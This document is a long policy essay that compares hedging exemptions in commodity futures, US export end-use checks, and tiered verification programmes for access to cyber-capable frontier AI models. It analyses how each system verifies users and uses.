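Under the 1936 law, a hedge had to offset a purchase or sale of the same physical commodity. A merchant who had bought five million bushels of wheat could therefore sell futures on five million, while a speculator was limited to two million. The merchant couldn't use the exemption to sell futures on nine million bushels, because he would have no wheat to offset the other four million. The Federal Trade Commission had noted this limit in 1926, when it called hedges "self-limiting" in quantity.

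The exemption is a rule about the trader, so it is closer to user verification than to a use-share test. An exempt trader can hold any number of wheat contracts, while other traders face a cap, and none of them has to prove anything about the rest of the market. The rule also doesn't limit total speculation, since a thousand speculators who each stay just under the cap can together hold most of a market. Herbert Hoover, who had run the wartime food administration, thought this was fine. He testified in 1921 that speculative trades in small quantities tend to "neutralize each other", and that the danger comes when one person handles most of them.

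The definition of hedging broadened over time. In 1956 Congress let businesses hedge purchases and sales that they only expected to make. In 1974 it left the definition largely to the CFTC, which by 1987 accepted many financial strategies for reducing risk. In 1991 CFTC staff exempted a swap dealer from position limits on futures it used to offset swaps sold to commodity index investors. The futures had to match a specific price risk, could not exceed it in value, and could not remain open into the delivery month. Staff refused such exemptions to exchange-traded funds that tracked the same kind of index, although in 2006 staff promised not to enforce the agricultural limits against two fund managers. By 2009 the CFTC was asking whether swap dealers should keep their exemption.

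This history suggests that verification is harder than it looks in the wheat merchant's case. A regulator can easily check a silo, but deciding whether a bank is hedging when it passes on an investor's bet requires a view about what the exemption is for. The CFTC changed its view as new businesses asked for the exemption.

### Working's index

Even a perfect count of hedgers and speculators would be hard to interpret, because hedgers need somebody to trade with. The economist Holbrook Working devised an index that compares the amount of speculation with the amount hedgers need.

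Call hedgers' short positions HS and their long positions HL, and speculators' short and long positions SS and SL. In many markets HS is larger than HL, since farmers and merchants who own a crop hedge by selling. When HS is at least as large as HL, the index is

T = 1 + SS / (HL + HS).

Suppose hedgers have sold 60 contracts and bought 20, while speculators have bought 55 and sold 15. That makes 75 long positions and 75 short ones, and hedgers hold 80 of the 150, or 53 percent.

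If hedgers who bought were paired with hedgers who sold, they would cover 20 of the hedgers' 60 sales. Speculators would have to buy the other 40. They bought 55, and other speculators sold them the extra 15. The index, T, compares this surplus with total hedging, which is 60 sales plus 20 purchases. Here T is 1 + 15/80, or about 1.19, so surplus speculation equals about 19 percent of hedging. When T is 1, there is no surplus.

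Now suppose every hedger is a farmer who wants to sell. Farmers sell 60 contracts, speculators buy all 60, and there are no other trades. The hedging share has fallen to 50 percent, the highest it can be when all the hedgers are on one side, even though every speculator is buying from a farmer who needs a buyer. In a second market, hedgers have bought 60 contracts and sold 60, so they could have traded entirely with each other, and speculators have also bought 60 and sold 60. The hedging share is again 50 percent, but all the speculation is surplus and T is 1.5.

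| Market | HS | HL | SL | SS | Hedging share | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 60 | 20 | 55 | 15 | 53% | 1.19 |
| All hedgers are sellers | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Hedgers match each other | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50% | 1.50 |
| First example, hedgers' longs reclassified as speculation | 60 | 0 | 75 | 15 | 40% | 1.25 |

The second market has a lower hedging share than the first but less unnecessary speculation, so a low share doesn't necessarily mean a bad market. Berkovitz quotes the president of the Kansas City Board of Trade, who warned senators in 1921 that regulation would reduce speculation so far "as to make hedging a most difficult thing". He stood to gain from more trading, but the arithmetic supports his claim up to the point where T reaches 1.

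Some surplus speculation is probably useful too. The index pairs hedgers as if they had all arrived at once, but a farmer who wants to sell on Monday may not be able to wait for a miller who wants to buy on Thursday. A speculator can buy from the farmer and sell to the miller later. Cochrane makes the same point about company shares, arguing that anyone who needs to sell in a hurry would struggle to find a buyer if speculators were banned. Working's formula doesn't set a pass mark for how much surplus is enough.

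The hedging share also depends on the classifications described above. The last row of the table shows the first market if the 20 contracts hedgers bought belong to swap dealers passing on investors' bets. If a regulator counts those contracts as speculation, the hedging share drops from 53 to 40 percent, and the market fails a 50 percent test it had passed, even though no new trades took place.

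### Forecasting the mix for a new product

Posner and Weyl's test requires a product to serve hedging more often than speculation, so the farmers' market would seem to fail if half the positions belong to speculators. Posner and Weyl don't discuss Working's index, but their account of hedging suggests that the agency should count contracts that serve a hedger, rather than positions. They regard a trade as a hedge when it moves a risk to someone better able to carry it, so a well-diversified speculator who buys from a farmer resembles an insurance company. In the first example hedgers are the sellers in 60 of the 75 contracts, so at least 80 percent would count as hedging. Posner and Weyl would in any case approve commodity futures, whatever the harm from speculation, because farmers, merchants and governments use the prices to make decisions.

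To judge a product that doesn't exist yet, the agency would estimate how much hedgers would pay for it, given their next-best way of protecting themselves. It would then estimate four kinds of speculative demand. The first comes from people who disagree about what will happen. The second comes from banks that use the product to get around regulations, for example by taking on more risk than their capital rules are meant to allow. The agency could look for such opportunities in the portfolios that banks already disclose. The third comes from companies that use the product to reduce their taxes. The fourth comes from exploiting buyers' crude rules of thumb, such as a pension fund's habit of buying anything with a top credit rating. The agency could estimate that demand from sales of earlier highly rated products.

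Posner and Weyl illustrate the calculation with a security, proposed by the economist Robert Shiller, that would pay out according to the economic growth of large countries. People could use it to insure against a recession that threatened their jobs. Using more than forty years of data, Athanasoulis and Shiller estimated that this insurance would be worth about $400 to each American. The economist Alp Simsek then estimated how much people might bet, assuming that investors traded on their beliefs and disagreed about as much as the professional forecasters surveyed by the Philadelphia Federal Reserve. He found that the extra risk would cost people thousands of dollars each. Speculation would outweigh hedging even if the public disagreed only a tenth as much as the forecasters.

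The result looks like a clear rejection, but Posner and Weyl call it a close case after considering benefits that neither calculation includes, such as better information for governments and new ways to finance them. So even in their most quantitative example, the conclusion depended heavily on factors they didn't quantify.

### Cochrane's objections

Cochrane argues that after 400 years of trading, economists still don't agree on which uses of shares and options are speculative. He challenges Posner and Weyl to produce one evaluation, even of an existing security, that survives scrutiny and is certain enough to justify a federal ban. Their paper comes closest with Simsek's calculation, which they themselves call extremely primitive. They had already answered such doubts by saying that the agency needs only a practical estimate for the short to medium term.

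Their plan also requires good data on past products. They would use regressions to find out which features attracted speculators, and they say one can measure past speculation "fairly easily" by subtracting estimated hedging and other demand from total trading. Cochrane says nobody has credibly run even one such regression. The Commitments of Traders reports suggest he is right to doubt that the measurement is easy. They come from mandatory daily reporting in some of the best-documented markets in the world, and still mix a grain company's bets with its hedges. An AI developer would face a similar problem and would have no equivalent of Form 40 for its users.

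He also mocks the idea of surveying forecasters. He suggests that if a hundred analysts had all of a company's data except its share price, few might guess the price to within a factor of ten. By that measure, ordinary shares would seem excellent for gambling. Posner and Weyl can answer that their test also counts the capital that shares bring to good businesses, but the decision would then again depend on the factors that are hardest to measure.

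House-price derivatives provide a rough check on the forecasts. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange listed them in 2006, and homeowners could have used them to protect themselves against a fall in prices. Posner and Weyl think their agency would have approved them. Hardly anybody traded them: positions came to only $612 million over the next year and a half, and the market later shrank. Posner and Weyl conclude that the agency would have badly misjudged the scale of the product's effect but got the direction right, since what little effect it had seems to have been good. This gives some support to a test based only on which use is larger, but the evidence is weak because the product had so few users.

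Options are a better test of the disagreement, because both sides accept much of the history. Cochrane says that traders invented options purely to speculate and discovered their use for hedging much later. Posner and Weyl agree that their agency would probably have banned share options when they were new. They add that people have since learned how to value options, governments have closed the tax and capital loopholes, and the prices now give policymakers useful information, so the benefits may outweigh the remaining harm. They conclude that new products are the most dangerous, because markets haven't yet adapted to them. Cochrane would see the same history as a reason not to have the agency, since a ban might have prevented anybody from finding the good uses. On either view, the early mix of uses is weak evidence about the later one. The two sides disagree about how much damage people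 do while they learn to use a new product, and Posner and Weyl have the 2008 crisis in mind.

Cochrane also argues that a new agency can't foresee which products banks will use to evade regulation, since regulators often fail to notice the evasion for ten years or more. If the agency could foresee it, he says, regulators would be able to stop the practice themselves. He calls this an "airtight logical proof". The argument is good but not airtight, because a regulator may understand a loophole but lack the power to close it, and a firm that needs approval has to hand over documents that a bank inspector might never see.

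However, the documents may not exist. According to Cochrane, new financial products typically begin when one company asks a bank for an unusual contract. Others copy it, exchanges standardise it, and speculators arrive last. So when a product is invented, there is no planned market or study of demand for the agency to check. The natural response is provisional approval, which would let the agency wait until the wider market appeared, but the agency would lose most of the advantage of acting first.

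A 2012 post on the blog Truth on the Market, responding to a newspaper account of the proposal, predicted that officials would refuse too many products, because the press and Congress would blame them for a harmful one but seldom notice a useful one that never appeared. The post cited Massachusetts regulators, who once barred the sale of Apple's first public shares because they thought the price too high. Posner and Weyl reply that financial losses are less vivid than deaths from a bad drug, so officials would feel less pressure, and that society loses less by going without a new derivative than without a new medicine. The CFTC's record under Guideline No. 1 is also weak evidence against the prediction. It is weak because officials who had to find that hedgers were in the majority would have had many more reasons to refuse.

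## End-use checks on controlled exports

Officials who license exports decide whether one named buyer is likely to use one shipment as declared, and they may later send someone to check. They don't have to forecast how everybody will use a product, so they avoid most of the estimates that Cochrane thought impossible. But they do have to find out what buyers in other countries are doing, and some of those buyers have good reasons to lie.

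In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use goods such as advanced semiconductors, while the State Department licenses most military equipment. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the bureau processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025 and took an average of 62 days on each. In fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Only 54 were pre-license checks, done before BIS decides on an application, and the other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, done after the goods have left.

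BIS also checks exports that need no licence, so the 6 percent figure is not the share of licences that lead to a check. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published two reports on the system in 2025, both with the main title *Export Controls*. The June report shows that checks roughly kept pace with licensing between 2013 and 2023. Licence applications rose by 53 percent, to 37,943, and end-use checks rose by 46 percent, to 1,509.

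### From application to inspection

Suppose an American company wants to sell a precision machine tool to a workshop in Dubai. The tool can cut parts for civilian pumps or for missiles. The company applies for a licence, names the workshop and anyone else involved in the sale, and declares that the tool will make pump parts.

BIS compares the names with its internal watch list. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review the application, and each recommends approving it, denying it or returning it without a decision. If they disagree, the application goes to an interagency committee. BIS writes reports on how risky particular foreign buyers are, but it keeps them on a classified site that few people in the other departments can open. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to start a formal dispute, because BIS shares more information during disputes.

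If BIS has doubts about the workshop, it can ask for a pre-license check, for which its guidance allows 14 days. An export control officer, usually a former criminal investigator stationed at an American embassy, visits the address to check whether the workshop is a real business that could plausibly want the tool. Only 54 of these visits take place in a year, so BIS decides nearly every application from documents and databases.

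After the tool ships, a BIS specialist may pick the sale for a post-shipment verification, which the officer should carry out within 60 days of the request. The specialist tries to collect the licence and its conditions, the shipping papers, the invoice, and a description or photographs of the tool, and tells the foreign government, the workshop or both about the visit. At the workshop, the officer can look for the tool, compare it with the papers and ask what it is used to make.

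The officer sees the workshop on a single day, often one the owner knew about beforehand. A tool that is cutting pump parts that day may have cut missile parts the day before, and the owner can sell it after the officer leaves. Software and technical drawings are even harder to check, because an officer can confirm that the buyer has a file but not that nobody else has a copy.

Goods can also be diverted long after an honest first sale. GAO's February 2025 report on firearms, *Export Controls*, describes a gun that an American exporter shipped legally to Peru under a Commerce licence and that was later used to assassinate an Ecuadorian presidential candidate.

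After the visit, the officer recommends one of three ratings, and a BIS supervisor makes the final decision. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying with the licence and the export rules. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as a tool that has gone to somebody else. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the owner refused entry, the business had vanished or nobody could say where the tool was.

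### What follows a bad result

If a pre-license check goes badly, BIS can refuse the license and the tool never leaves the United States. After shipment, it's usually too late to get the tool back, so a bad result mostly affects the workshop's future purchases.

After an unfavourable or unverified check, BIS specialists must add the workshop to an internal watch list, which triggers closer screening the next time the workshop's name appears on an application. If the check was unfavourable, they must also open an investigative lead, a preliminary inquiry that can become a criminal or administrative case. If it was unverified, they can nominate the workshop for the Unverified List, a published list of foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. Exporters face tighter restrictions when they sell to anyone on that list.

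The Entity List is more serious. It names parties that officials reasonably believe are acting against US national security or foreign policy, or are at significant risk of doing so. A check can lead to a listing, but officials also use intelligence and other evidence. Exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to a listed party, and refusal is likely but not certain. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for sales to listed companies, mostly the Chinese firms SMIC and Huawei, and that 16 new ones were granted in the last nine months of 2025. The bureau plainly wants to look stricter than it was under the previous administration, but by its own count it has granted licences under both.

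BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from taking part in US exports. It issued 29 in fiscal 2025 against parties with criminal convictions. Exporters also risk large penalties. Cadence Design Systems agreed in 2025 to pay BIS $95 million for sending chip-design software and hardware to listed parties in China. BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal 2025, but these are a poor measure of what end-use checks achieve, since some of those convicted had smuggled stolen cars, heroin or guns.

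All these decisions concern a transaction or a user. Suppose 1,000 workshops want the machine tool, and 950 of them make civilian parts while 50 make missile parts. A use-share test with a 99 percent threshold would keep the tool from all of them. A licensing system is meant to refuse only the 50, and if it approves one of those by mistake, the 950 can still buy.

Officials do sometimes judge whole groups. BIS refuses licences for high-risk goods to Russia as a matter of policy. From 2024 until it changed its firearms rules in September 2025, it also had a presumption of denying licences for gun sales to non-government buyers in 36 countries where it thought diversion or misuse was likely. An honest gun shop in one of those countries was disadvantaged because of what other buyers there might do, much as an honest maintainer would be under a use-share test. But BIS chose the countries by risk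 and did not require a minimum share of honest buyers.

### The 2026 audits

The Commerce Department's inspector general examined BIS's checks twice in 2026. The June report, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covers China and Hong Kong. According to the report, post-shipment verifications reach less than 1 percent of exports each year. More precisely, the share was about 0.007 percent, or one verification for every 14,600 exports.

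| Fiscal year | Post-shipment verifications | Exports to China and Hong Kong (millions) | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 | 10,300 |
| All five years | 642 | 9.35 | 14,600 |

Of the 642 verifications that BIS approved over those five years, 99 were still open months or years later. In 23 of these cases, nobody had carried out the check. The goods were worth about $1.75 million and included items of concern for reasons such as national security or weapons of mass destruction.

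In most of the other 76 cases, an officer had made the visit but the specialist had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows ten days for this after a favourable visit and five after a bad one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and two for more than four years. Because of the delay, specialists did not open investigative leads in five cases, and in 13 they did not put Chinese parties with bad results on the watch list. Those parties could keep applying for American goods without the extra screening.

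BIS managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. Their case-tracking system doesn't send reminders, so supervisors have to open records one at a time to find overdue checks. BIS accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to monitor each check until it closes and to report the results to senior officials. It rejected their conclusion that it had "not taken adequate action" on China, because they had looked at only one part of its enforcement work. That is a reasonable objection to the wording, since the auditors didn't assess seizures or prosecutions, but it doesn't excuse leaving a bad result unread for a year.

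The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's May 2026 report, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement*, covers Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS was already refusing to license high-risk goods for those countries, so its specialists looked for buyers elsewhere who might be passing goods on to them.

The eight specialists who selected the checks had no common method, and most did not know about or use the main document that defines a high-risk transaction. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Some looked into a buyer's history, and others didn't mention doing so. None prepared a risk assessment for their region or recorded why they had picked particular shipments. They worked largely by hand, using spreadsheets and searching millions of shipping records, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding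 a needle in a haystack". The inspector general had criticised BIS for similar inconsistency in 2020. BIS responded with guides that explained how to enter data but not how to choose a shipment.

The records of completed checks were also incomplete. The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that for 111, the case system lacked shipping papers or evidence from the visit. Specialists later produced documents for 79 but could find nothing for seven, not even the officer's report. Supervisors had therefore approved some ratings without seeing the photographs or papers that could have shown whether they were right.

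BIS carried out 676 end-use checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus in the two years. It rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Specialists failed to open a lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. Only 26 of the 94 unverified checks led to a timely watch-list entry. In 53 cases the entry came at least 60 days late, once after 706 days, and in 15 it never came. One buyer, a company supposedly in Hong Kong, had no premises there and hadn't answered the request for a visit. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. BIS supervisors blamed staff turnover.

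BIS replied that total exports are the wrong denominator because most American exports are outside its authority or harmless. Harmless goods, such as soybeans, do not need inspection. A narrower comparison gives higher coverage, at least for firearms. According to GAO, Commerce's 310 firearms checks in fiscal 2021 to 2023 equalled 1.6 percent of the licence applications it decided. Neither BIS nor the auditors have published a comparable figure for other sensitive goods.

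The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General also asked BIS to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS declined, saying an "arbitrary number" might make officers rush their visits to meet it. The Office replied that BIS already sets itself annual targets for checks. BIS's worry is plausible, but without such an assessment Congress has little basis for deciding whether the eleven export control officers BIS had abroad during the period were too few.

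### Inspectors who also promote exports

In October 2024, 26 of the 36 countries with a high risk of firearms diversion had no export control officer assigned, including most of those in Africa and the Americas. BIS can send pairs of special agents from the United States on trips of about two weeks, but they know less about local business than the officers do. They also need weeks to arrange a visit, so they carry out few pre-license checks.

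When neither is available, BIS asks a diplomat to do the check, often an officer of the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports. The same officer may introduce a US gunmaker to a foreign distributor and later have to judge whether that distributor can be trusted with guns. An unfavourable finding could block sales that the officer's agency would count as successes.

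GAO found that trade officers did 14 firearms checks in ten countries in fiscal 2021 to 2023. In 11 of them, the officer who conducted or helped with the check was also responsible for recruiting buyers from that country for the SHOT Show, an American gun trade fair. In two, the officer signed up the buyers as delegates to the fair while still checking them. GAO doesn't claim any of these officers reached a wrong result, and they did only about 5 percent of the firearms checks. But most of their checks were pre-license checks, where a favourable result releases the goods, and BIS officials regard those as the riskiest kind. Commerce agreed to write rules for such conflicts of interest.

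An AI company that vets applicants for a model it sells has a similar conflict, since every rejection costs it a customer.

### Blue Lantern and the bias of targeted checks

The State Department runs its own checks on exports of weapons and other defence articles under a programme called Blue Lantern. *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, a summary of State's fiscal 2024 report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives 123 unfavourable results out of 341 closed cases, or 36 percent. In fiscal 2025 State closed over 350 cases and the unfavourable share fell to 27 percent, according to the firm's summary for that year.

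The State Department stresses that it looks for the transactions most at risk of diversion or misuse rather than choosing cases at random, as Jensen notes in a legal commentary on earlier Blue Lantern reports. The figures therefore don't establish that around a third of American weapons exports end up in the wrong hands, or that the problem shrank by a quarter in a year.

Suppose, for example, there are 100,000 shipments in a year. Officials flag the 1,000 that look most suspicious, check 100 of those and find that 20 have gone astray. If the 100 are typical of the flagged group, about 200 of the 1,000 flagged shipments have gone astray. The checks provide no information about the other 99,000, so officials would report the same 20 percent however many of those had gone astray. If one in a thousand has, the total is about 300 shipments, or 0.3 percent. If one in twenty has, the total is about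 5,150, or just over 5 percent.

The reported rate can also change while diversion stays the same. Suppose officials check the 100 most suspicious shipments and find 36 bad ones. The next year they check the top 150. The extra 50 are less suspicious and only five are bad, so the rate falls from 36 percent to 27 percent (41 of 150). An increase in checks probably doesn't fully explain the fall in Blue Lantern's figure, because State closed about the same number of cases in both years, but its choice of cases may well have changed.

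The regional results suggest that the figures are unstable. In one year, the unfavourable rate fell from 41 to 22 percent in Europe and rose from 17 to 50 percent in South and Central Asia. State began only 2 percent of its 2024 checks in South and Central Asia, or about six, so one or two cases could change the rate there substantially.

An unfavourable result also doesn't necessarily mean that goods were diverted. In fiscal 2025 the most common reason was a refusal to cooperate, which accounted for 55 of roughly 95 cases. In others, officials had bad information about a foreign party, couldn't confirm an order or found that the storage wasn't secure. BIS defended its Russia work by noting that almost 20 percent of the checks were "non-favorable", but most of those were unverified. Only 38 of the 676 checks, or 6 percent, showed signs of a violation.

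Comparisons between agencies have the same problem. State rated 73 percent of its firearms checks favourable in fiscal 2017 to 2019. After Commerce took over most of these exports in 2020, it rated 92 percent favourable in fiscal 2021 to 2023. At least part of the rise probably reflects a difference in the checks rather than more honest buyers. Most of State's cases included a pre-license check, while most of Commerce's were post-shipment verifications of buyers who had already obtained a licence. GAO also warns that differences in the two departments' licensing rules could make comparisons of their applications misleading.

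The main obstacle to estimating diversion is that BIS doesn't select shipments for checks at random, not that it checks so few. If it had picked 600 of the 9.3 million shipments at random and found that 5 percent had been diverted, it could have concluded with reasonable confidence that the true figure was between about 3 and 7 percent, assuming that its officers could recognise diversion when they saw it. But its eleven officers would have spent much of their time looking at harmless goods. BIS sensibly uses its checks to catch violators instead, so the results can't serve as evidence for a use-share test.

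### Why a few checks may still be worthwhile

End-use checks can deter distributors who will probably never be checked. Suppose a distributor can make an extra $20,000 by diverting a shipment, but would lose $1 million in future business if BIS found out and cut off its supplies. Diversion is unprofitable if the chance of getting caught exceeds 2 percent. If BIS chose shipments at random at the rate in the China audit, the chance would be far too small to deter the distributor. But if BIS checks one in 20 shipments to such distributors and detects half of the diversions among those it checks, the chance is 2.5 percent, which is just enough.

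So when few shipments are checked, deterrence depends on choosing the right ones to check and punishing those who fail. The Russia audit found weaknesses in both, and the China audit found weaknesses in punishment. A distributor would have less to fear if it knew that BIS might take two years to put it on a watch list. Prosecution is also slow. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus in the two years the auditors examined and had closed only seven, since a case generally takes four to five years.

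The argument that checks provide useful information is stronger, because it holds even if they deter no one. An honest workshop usually benefits from letting the officer in, since a good result helps it buy again. A refusal is therefore informative even without an inspection, although a foreign government may sometimes be blocking the visit. One bad result can affect every later application that names the same party. The State Department's watch list has about 295,000 entries, and the department reviewed 173,514 possible matches in fiscal 2025.

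Neither department has shown how much diversion its checks prevent. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General concluded that BIS has "no real ability" to measure how much the checks improve compliance. BIS cites its 20 percent rate of bad results as proof that the checks work. That rate is decent evidence that specialists can find suspicious buyers, even with poor methods. It is weaker evidence of deterrence, because buyers who feared a check would have been more likely to comply or stay away. Congress may eventually get better data. It amended the export control law in 2025 to require annual reports related to end-use checks, according to Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025).

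### Advanced AI chips

BIS also uses end-use rules to control the chips that companies need to train and run large AI models. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing of advanced chips to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but GAO determined that the announcement was not a final action, and the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026 (Gayed 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*).

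Chips remained controlled after the repeal. BIS restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rules in force since 19 November. BIS also added requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States can qualify for an exemption from the five-country requirement, but the exporter must report the sale.

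In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, the declared buyers existed largely to meet paperwork requirements. Pre-license visits are meant to detect such buyers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has also become more willing to license sales of some chips to China itself. Its January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The rule requires the exporter to certify that the United States has enough supply, that production for China won't take factory capacity from American customers, that the recipient has adequate security procedures and that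 an independent laboratory has tested the chips. Only the certification about security procedures concerns the recipient's conduct, and none requires a minimum share of civilian use.

The November rule also covers people who use chips without possessing them. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in another country and train a model on chips that stay with their declared owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop companies from getting around the restrictions on shipments in this way. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

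Depending on how BIS measures "significant", this may be the closest export control comes to a use-share test, because it is based on how much of a certain kind of use a facility allows. But it applies to one data centre at a time and classifies use by the customer's nationality, not by what the customer is computing. It also covers only computing power, whereas the June 2026 White House order deals with AI models themselves. An officer who visits the data centre can count the chips but must rely on the operator's records to learn who is using them.

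## How access to frontier AI models is granted and withdrawn

A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet normally keeps the model on servers it owns or rents. It can therefore record what each customer asks for and quickly cut a customer off, which an exporter of machine tools cannot do. Anthropic and OpenAI use this control to give ordinary customers a version that refuses much security work and to give people who pass a check a version that refuses less.

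### Project Glasswing and the case for defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a small group of organisations so they could prepare their defences, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) puts the number of organisations at about 40, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts it at roughly 50.

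Anthropic added about 150 more partners in June, including power, water, healthcare and hardware companies. It chose organisations whose software would cause catastrophic harm if compromised, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements for guarding the model.

IAPS, which calls this strategy differential access, argues that attackers may adopt AI faster than defenders because attackers have fewer rules to follow, while hospitals and utilities often lack money and expertise. If everyone got a new bug-finding model on the same day, attackers could exploit many flaws before defenders had looked for them. A head start lets some defenders look first. IAPS would choose these defenders by how securely they can use the tool and how much other people depend on them, and would let a few have even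 the most dangerous capabilities.

A head start helps defenders only to the extent that flaws are fixed during it. If a model finds 1,000 serious flaws at once and maintainers can fix 100 a month, 400 remain for attackers to find after a six-month head start, and 600 after a four-month one. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in about two months, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. The company expected many others to have comparable models within six to twelve months. OpenAI may have been closer than that. In August it delayed its Astra model because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

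OpenAI objected to the small scale of this approach. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published the month Glasswing began, argued that attackers would not wait and already had useful models, so defenders at every level needed better ones. OpenAI sells a competing product and benefited from the contrast. But Anthropic conceded much of the point in June. Glasswing then had about 200 members, and Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

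A developer can reach more defenders by giving them a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that uses Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to scan a customer's code. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask the model to write an attack. This removes much of the danger, but a list of flaws is also useful to an intruder, and anyone can copy open-source code. The safeguard therefore depends partly on customers scanning only code that belongs to them.

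### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic also ran the Cyber Verification Program, which at first had a single tier and covered only its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026 it divided the programme into three tiers and added the Mythos models to all of them. Security teams no longer needed a place in Glasswing to apply for Mythos.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
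|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus professional credentials or a record of testing | The same checks, plus authority to test critical systems and a reason why the Red Team tier is not enough |
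| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| US government's part | None stated | None stated | Helps to review every application |

The volunteer maintainer who wants to check her own code could apply for Defense Access with a paid account. Anthropic would ask for a government photo ID, perhaps a live selfie, and a description of her work. She could not apply for Red Team Access because that tier is for organisations.

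A firm that tests other companies' defences can qualify for the Red Team tier with one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation from a body like CREST or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for reporting a flaw. A small firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year, and even then approval isn't guaranteed.

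A company with its own testing team must show that it has a real security programme and provide some evidence of the team's skill. It must also name the team's leader and confirm that somebody with authority over the target approves each test in advance. All Red Team applicants must vouch for controls such as background checks and company-owned devices.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. A company doesn't qualify just because it runs a power grid, since most of its security staff defend the grid and don't need to attack it. Anthropic reviews every application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Its description of the programme doesn't state whether officials can veto an applicant.

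Some conduct is off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Approval covers only an organisation's own work. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients needs a second approval for each service, and it can't yet offer a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves.

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but organisations that already have a data-retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally without retention. Where data is retained, Anthropic can review months of requests, which gives it a better view than an export control officer gets from a single visit. But a stored request to break into a server doesn't show whether the server's owner agreed, so Anthropic asks in-house teams in the Red Team tier about authorisation before they start.

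Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If a company using the API exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces also lose access to the programme until it removes the extra users.

### Offensive teams and commercial traders

Anthropic says Red Team Access is meant for testing firms and in-house teams "whose core work is offensive". CFTC staff similarly classify a futures trader by its main line of business. Both use a person's or firm's work as a proxy for intent, because intent is much harder to check.

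The substitution can fail for testers just as it does for a grain company that also bets on wheat prices. If a tester on an approved team attacks a former client without permission, the attack comes from an approved account, and the team's core work is still legitimate.

Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that the target's owner has approved each test. This check brings its policy closer to the bona fide hedging exemption, which depended on a real transaction. But that exemption also capped the size of the hedge, while Anthropic's seat limit restricts only the number of people. With automated agents, 75 testers can attack far more systems than 75 working by hand.

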